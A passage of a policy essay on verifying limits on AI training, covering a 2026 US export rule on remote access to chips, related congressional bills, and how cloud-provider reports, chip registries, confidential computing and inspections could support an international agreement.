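But the threshold measures only hardware, and the size of a training run also depends on how long the hardware is used. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s in one data centre stays below the threshold however long the rental lasts, and could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The rule therefore cannot be used to verify a limit on the size of a training run, although it makes large runs much slower for anyone who stays below the threshold.

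BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers" so that an operator cannot avoid the duty by splitting a customer's chips among connected buildings, for example by providing 500 in each of three. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This rule is less likely to apply if the customer rents 500 chips from each of three unrelated companies. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity" in some places and "companies" in others, so it is also unclear how to count several small customers at one site.

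### Data centres inside the United States

Summaries of the rule differ on whether it covers data centres in the United States. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", and Stan refers to any data centre anywhere. But the rule's opening summary refers to "overseas data centers", and BIS's press release refers to third countries.

The scope of the licence duty strongly supports the narrower reading. The duty applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within the same foreign country. If Nvidia delivers a chip to a data centre in Virginia and the chip stays there, none of these has taken place. Wiley Rein's alert also concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does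 not entirely overturn it.

The 30,000 H100s that the young company wants are about 40 times the threshold. If its parent is in Shanghai, a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to serve it, but a data centre in Virginia appears not to need one under this rule. If its parent is in San Francisco, neither data centre needs a remote-access licence.

Congress has considered closing this gap. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS bases its controls, does not explicitly address remote access, as Dave McCormick's office noted in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of controlled items through a network, including chips in the United States, but providers would have no new duties until BIS used that power. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January, according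 to Chemical Facility Security News in *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The Senate received it the next day, and Congress Docket's page on the *Remote Access Security Act* still listed that as the latest action in June.

Gottheimer's draft of January 2026 went further in one respect, since it would have made US providers verify all their foreign customers. They would also have had to notify the intelligence agencies when an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" used their services. The draft's title mentions AI training, but the duties do not depend on training or on any amount of computing power. On 30 June, Gottheimer introduced a milder bill, the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Moolenaar says in *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026)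 that the bill will "require" companies to verify their users. But Gottheimer's office describes voluntary reports, and the bill's official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications" to the government, which fits his office's account better.

| Measure | Who must be identified | What triggers the duty | What the government learns | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024: identity checks | Foreign customers and their owners | Any IaaS account | How the provider runs its checks | Never final |
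| Commerce proposal, 2024: training reports | Foreign customers | Training a large model with cyber capabilities | Customer, size and dates of the run | Never final |
| California's SB 1047 | Any customer | Enough computing power to train a covered model | Customer records, on request | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau | More than 12,000,000 TPP from data centres abroad | What licence applicants disclose | In force since 19 November 2026 |
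| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later BIS rules | Depends on later BIS rules | Depends on later BIS rules | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Nobody | None; reports are voluntary | Misuse that a provider chooses to report | Introduced in June 2026 |

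## Could provider reports verify an international agreement on AI?

Suppose a group of states, including the United States and China, agree that no one will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without telling the other members in advance. Each government will want evidence that the others are complying, but it can't demand documents from companies in the other states' territory. Cloud providers could supply some of that evidence, though in most versions of the idea, their reports would reach a foreign government only through the provider's own government.

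### One report, from data centre to treaty partner

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days from a provider in its own country, just enough to cross the threshold. The provider identifies the customer and files a report with the national authority, which at this point relies on the provider's staff for accurate information. If the customer has bribed one of them, the report might show 30,000 chips or describe the work as inference. The provider might also fail to file a report by mistake, for example because it treated two accounts with the same owner as two customers. The authority has a fair chance of discovering either problem, since it can demand the bills, question employees and compare the records with the building's electricity use.

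The authority then notifies the treaty partners, who can do none of those things. They have to trust that the provider reported honestly and that the authority passed the facts on unchanged. They could not tell a notice that understates the size of the run from an accurate one. If the government withholds the report, its partners receive nothing, just as they would if nobody had trained a large model.

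Reports become more useful once someone has found a suspicious run by other means. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that reporting duties help establish who is to blame. A provider or host government should notice a violation on its own premises sooner than a foreign inspector would. If it reports the customer, the customer is probably at fault. If inspectors find the run first and no one reported it, suspicion falls on whoever had the duty to report. This inference can be unfair, because a provider whose classifier missed a well-disguised run would look like an accomplice.

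Legally, the complaint would go to the government. *From Compute to Coercion*, which is about hostile acts short of war, suggests that a state could meet its duty of due diligence under international law by regulating compute providers. It does not claim that the providers themselves have such a general duty.

### When nobody in the chain wants to report

A provider's report on an ordinary customer is fairly credible because the provider would risk a penalty by hiding a training run and would gain only that customer's fees. This reasoning does not hold when the developer owns the data centre or has close financial ties to the provider. Heim and colleagues compare developers that run their own data centres to corporations that run their own banks, and suggest that antitrust law could limit the partnerships in which collusion is most tempting.

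A determined regulator could deal with such companies, but the government itself may want to keep a training run secret. It could use a commercial data centre for a military programme and order both the owner and the developer to say nothing. Treaty partners would then never see the provider's records, even if they were complete and accurate.

Heim and colleagues propose several ways to make providers report honestly, mostly with a domestic regulator in mind. A government could license providers, as some countries license the operators of critical infrastructure. If a provider filed false reports, the government could withdraw its licence or cut off its supply of advanced chips. These penalties are a serious threat to a company, but they would do little to persuade a rival state that the reports are true, because the rival suspects the very government that would impose them.

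Spot checks by the national regulator have the same weakness. Inspectors from a rival state or an international body would be far more convincing, although they could visit only the buildings they knew about. They could count the chips, compare the count with the provider's records and read the electricity meter themselves. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, a lack of cooperation can itself count as a sign of a violation, and the partners could draw the same inference from a refusal to let inspectors in.

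Whistleblowers might reveal training runs that provider reports miss. Developers publicly named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues that probably leaves out the people who build and maintain the data centres. A domestic whistleblower scheme sends their reports to their own government, which doesn't help if that government ordered the run. Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet inspectors regularly and in person, with questions limited to an agreed scope. A government could respond by using a small, carefully vetted team, which becomes easier as AI does more of the engineering.

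A chip registry, which records every sale and transfer of advanced chips, has the advantage that some of its entries can come from outside the suspected country. If Nvidia's records show that a provider in a third country bought 100,000 chips and the provider declares 60,000, the discrepancy can be investigated. Such records would persuade the United States more than China, which would have to trust an American company's account of chips delivered to other American companies. A registry also works badly for smuggled chips and those that China makes itself.

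The registry would need a low threshold as well. The revoked US order of 2023 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s. The 40,000 chips in the example would fall well below that threshold.

### Joining up national schemes

Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. Its members examine one another's laws and supervision, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short of the standards. A similar body for computing could agree on what providers must record and let national authorities share information about customers who use providers in several countries.

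The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses whether a country's system against money laundering works, but it does not audit individual payments. An equivalent body for AI could find that a country had good laws, competent examiners and honest providers, and still miss a secret training run. The comparison is also limited because most governments want to catch money launderers, whereas a government may see a secret training run as a national advantage. Heim and colleagues expect that some states, especially those that doubt the risks of AI, may advertise light regulation to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes.

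Customers could then avoid oversight by moving their training to data centres elsewhere, which they can use remotely without moving their staff. For the largest training runs, I think this is a minor concern in the short term, because tens of thousands of connected chips take time to install and need a great deal of electricity. The threat is more serious over several years, because providers can choose where to build.

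Heim and colleagues propose a "club" that sells cutting-edge chips only to countries with adequate oversight. Countries follow the FATF's standards partly because those that don't may lose easy access to American banks, and access to advanced chips could give them a similar reason to comply. A country such as Malaysia, which wants to host data centres and depends on imported chips, would have a strong reason to join. China has much less reason, since the United States already restricts its purchases and Chinese companies are developing their own chips. To attract China, the club would have to offer it chips that the United States now withholds. Heim and colleagues also warn that the approach could harm the American chip industry and would stop working if the United States and its partners lost their lead.

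### Privacy, espionage and geography

Even friendly governments disagree about sharing personal data. The EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because they did not protect Europeans' rights well enough. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to a third in September 2025. Requiring American providers to report on European customers to the US government could reopen the dispute, particularly if the reports included company owners' home addresses.

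To get around this, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the customer's own government. If a German company rented chips in Virginia, the provider would notify the German government, which would pass on what it had agreed to share with the US. They propose this only for allies, and it is a sensible arrangement in that case. Between rivals, the report would go to the government most likely to want it hidden.

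Reports would also be valuable to spies, because a rival could learn from a list of large training runs who is working at the frontier, where and on what scale. Foreign customers have some reason to doubt that a large provider will stay neutral. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to help the intelligence services when asked, and the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to get access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Microsoft proposed in 2017 that technology companies become a neutral "Digital Switzerland", but five years later it was helping to defend Ukrainian government networks against Russia.

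Few countries would have any reports to send. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) mapped the data-centre regions of six large American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023. It found regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had AI-relevant chips. China had 27 of the 101 regions with these chips and the United States had 22. Only the United States and the Netherlands had regions with H100s. The census is three years old, counts regions instead of chips, and leaves out private clusters and Google's own accelerators, so it gives only a rough picture.

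This concentration makes an agreement easier to negotiate, because an agreement among a few states could cover most of the hardware. But most governments would have no domestic providers to question and would depend on what they were told by the United States and China, the two states with the most to hide from each other.

### Does the US rule of November 2026 help?

The remote-access rule pushes data centres in many countries to find out who ultimately owns their Chinese customers. A shared scheme would also need to identify customers' ultimate owners, and it could reuse some of the procedures. The United States might also be able to bargain by offering to relax the rule for countries that accepted inspections.

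The Bureau of Industry and Security, however, presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions. China learns nothing from it about American training runs, so China doesn't benefit from complying. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese companies from the rest, and some may find it simpler to drop these customers.

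According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them abroad. This would make verification harder. When a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, a Malaysian or American provider has records of the run, and a government other than China's can ask for them. If the training moved to China, only Chinese companies and authorities would have those records.

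SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips, about 25 times as many as in the example. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a scheme that relied on foreign providers' records would miss a great deal of computing power. The rule may well reduce the number of large Chinese training runs, but it will probably also make the remaining ones harder to detect.

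### Proof without access to the code

Confidential computing might give a rival evidence it could check for itself. It uses a sealed area of a chip to keep code and data encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. When a program starts there, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and confirm that the chip ran that exact program.

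For an agreement on training, both sides would first inspect and approve a program that adds up the operations in a run. The developer would run it alongside the training code, and the treaty partner would receive one signed yes-or-no answer on whether the total exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The model and data would stay secret. This secrecy would also ease fears of espionage, because a government can't force a provider to hand over data the provider can't read.

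A single accurate certificate is not enough, because a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, save the model and continue on other chips under a second certificate. Each certificate therefore has to record which model the run started from, so that a verifier can add up the operations across all the runs. The developer must also be unable to delete a certificate or switch the system off. Baker and colleagues outline a method that uses secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. They say that developers have released a limited version of such certificates as open-source software, but they list the full problem as an open challenge, including how to identify models and data that someone has deliberately obscured.

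Nvidia's H100 already has a sealed area of this kind, and other designers, including Huawei, have built or announced versions of confidential computing. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had yet fully validated these methods for checking AI work in commercial use. The UK's AI Security Institute has since piloted confidential computing for safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging for tests of a finished model, but it is much harder to count the operations of a training run across tens of thousands of chips when the developer wants to cheat.

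Security is the main obstacle. Baker and colleagues expect that experts could hack current versions, and they cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory and extract signing keys from Intel and AMD machines. They could then make unprotected work look as if it were running on Nvidia chips in confidential mode.

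The attack requires physical access to the server. Chip companies mostly treat such attacks as outside the scope of their protections, which is reasonable when a customer wants to keep data from a remote hacker. Under a treaty, however, the server's owner is the one being checked, and has months of unsupervised access to it. The Chinese government would also have to believe that Nvidia had not given the US government a copy of the keys, and the US government would have to believe that Huawei had not given a copy to the Chinese government. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

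### Provider reports beside other evidence

Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims: the declared models came from the declared code and data, those models pass the agreed tests, all work at known data centres is accounted for, and there are no hidden data centres. A cheater will look for the claim that is easiest to fake, so strong evidence for three of them does not make up for weak evidence for the fourth. Provider reports mostly give evidence about known data centres. They give very little about hidden ones, because the owners are unlikely to report themselves.

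The same study describes six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four claims:

| Layer | How it works | What providers would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Use suitable chips and leave the features on | Current versions are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared work | Let inspectors install and examine the devices | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
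| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with the declared work and repeat samples of it | Allow the sensors and keep data for the repeats | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Let staff meet inspectors | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Make staff available | Some people lie well |
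| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Nothing | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Provider reports are not among the six main verification methods that Baker and colleagues propose. They list workload classification among 15 supplementary methods, because power readings and similar data are too coarse to fully settle any of the four claims they consider. Financial audits, the closest match to checking a cloud bill, are also on that list, but they warn that companies can forge documents. These judgements rest on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, not on trials, and the study covers rules far more detailed than a limit on the size of training runs. Billing records are more useful for checking a size limit alone. If inspectors have confirmed that a data centre holds 10,000 H100s, nobody can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations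 there in 90 days, whatever the owner reports.

Other writers also rely mainly on methods other than provider reports. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check whether they got the same snapshots. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines ten methods, including satellite sensing, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and data-centre inspections, but not routine reports by cloud providers on their customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes locating computing power from checking that known computing power is not being used for a large training run. Provider reports can help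 with the second task only after someone has done the first.

I think provider reports would be most useful as declarations that can be checked against other evidence. In nuclear arms control, states declare their facilities and inspectors check the declarations. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An intelligence agency that spots a new 100-megawatt building can ask why no provider has reported a large customer there. A government that wants to lie then has to keep the bills, electricity data, chip deliveries and employees' accounts consistent with one another for years, whereas without any declarations it only has to stay silent.

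Declarations would also be available much sooner than most of the technical layers. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurement could require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of devices. They think the layers that rely on people are closest to ready, and conclude that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until much more research is done.

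### The Manchester Compact

Britain has promised to seek an agreement on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four aims for this "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; that developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents; that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks; and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

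None of the four mentions cloud providers, customer checks or a limit on training, but the third comes closest. In Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister calls it "independent verification" and says the experts could work inside the AI labs. Such experts would probably know about a large training run long before a cloud provider's report reached the government. But they would be checking a company, and Burnham did not say whether one state could send experts into another's labs or see what experts there found.

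The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. A British cybersecurity bill will also bring data centres under new rules. As the government describes them, these rules would require data centres to protect against attacks and report serious ones within 24 hours, which they could do without asking customers what they are training.
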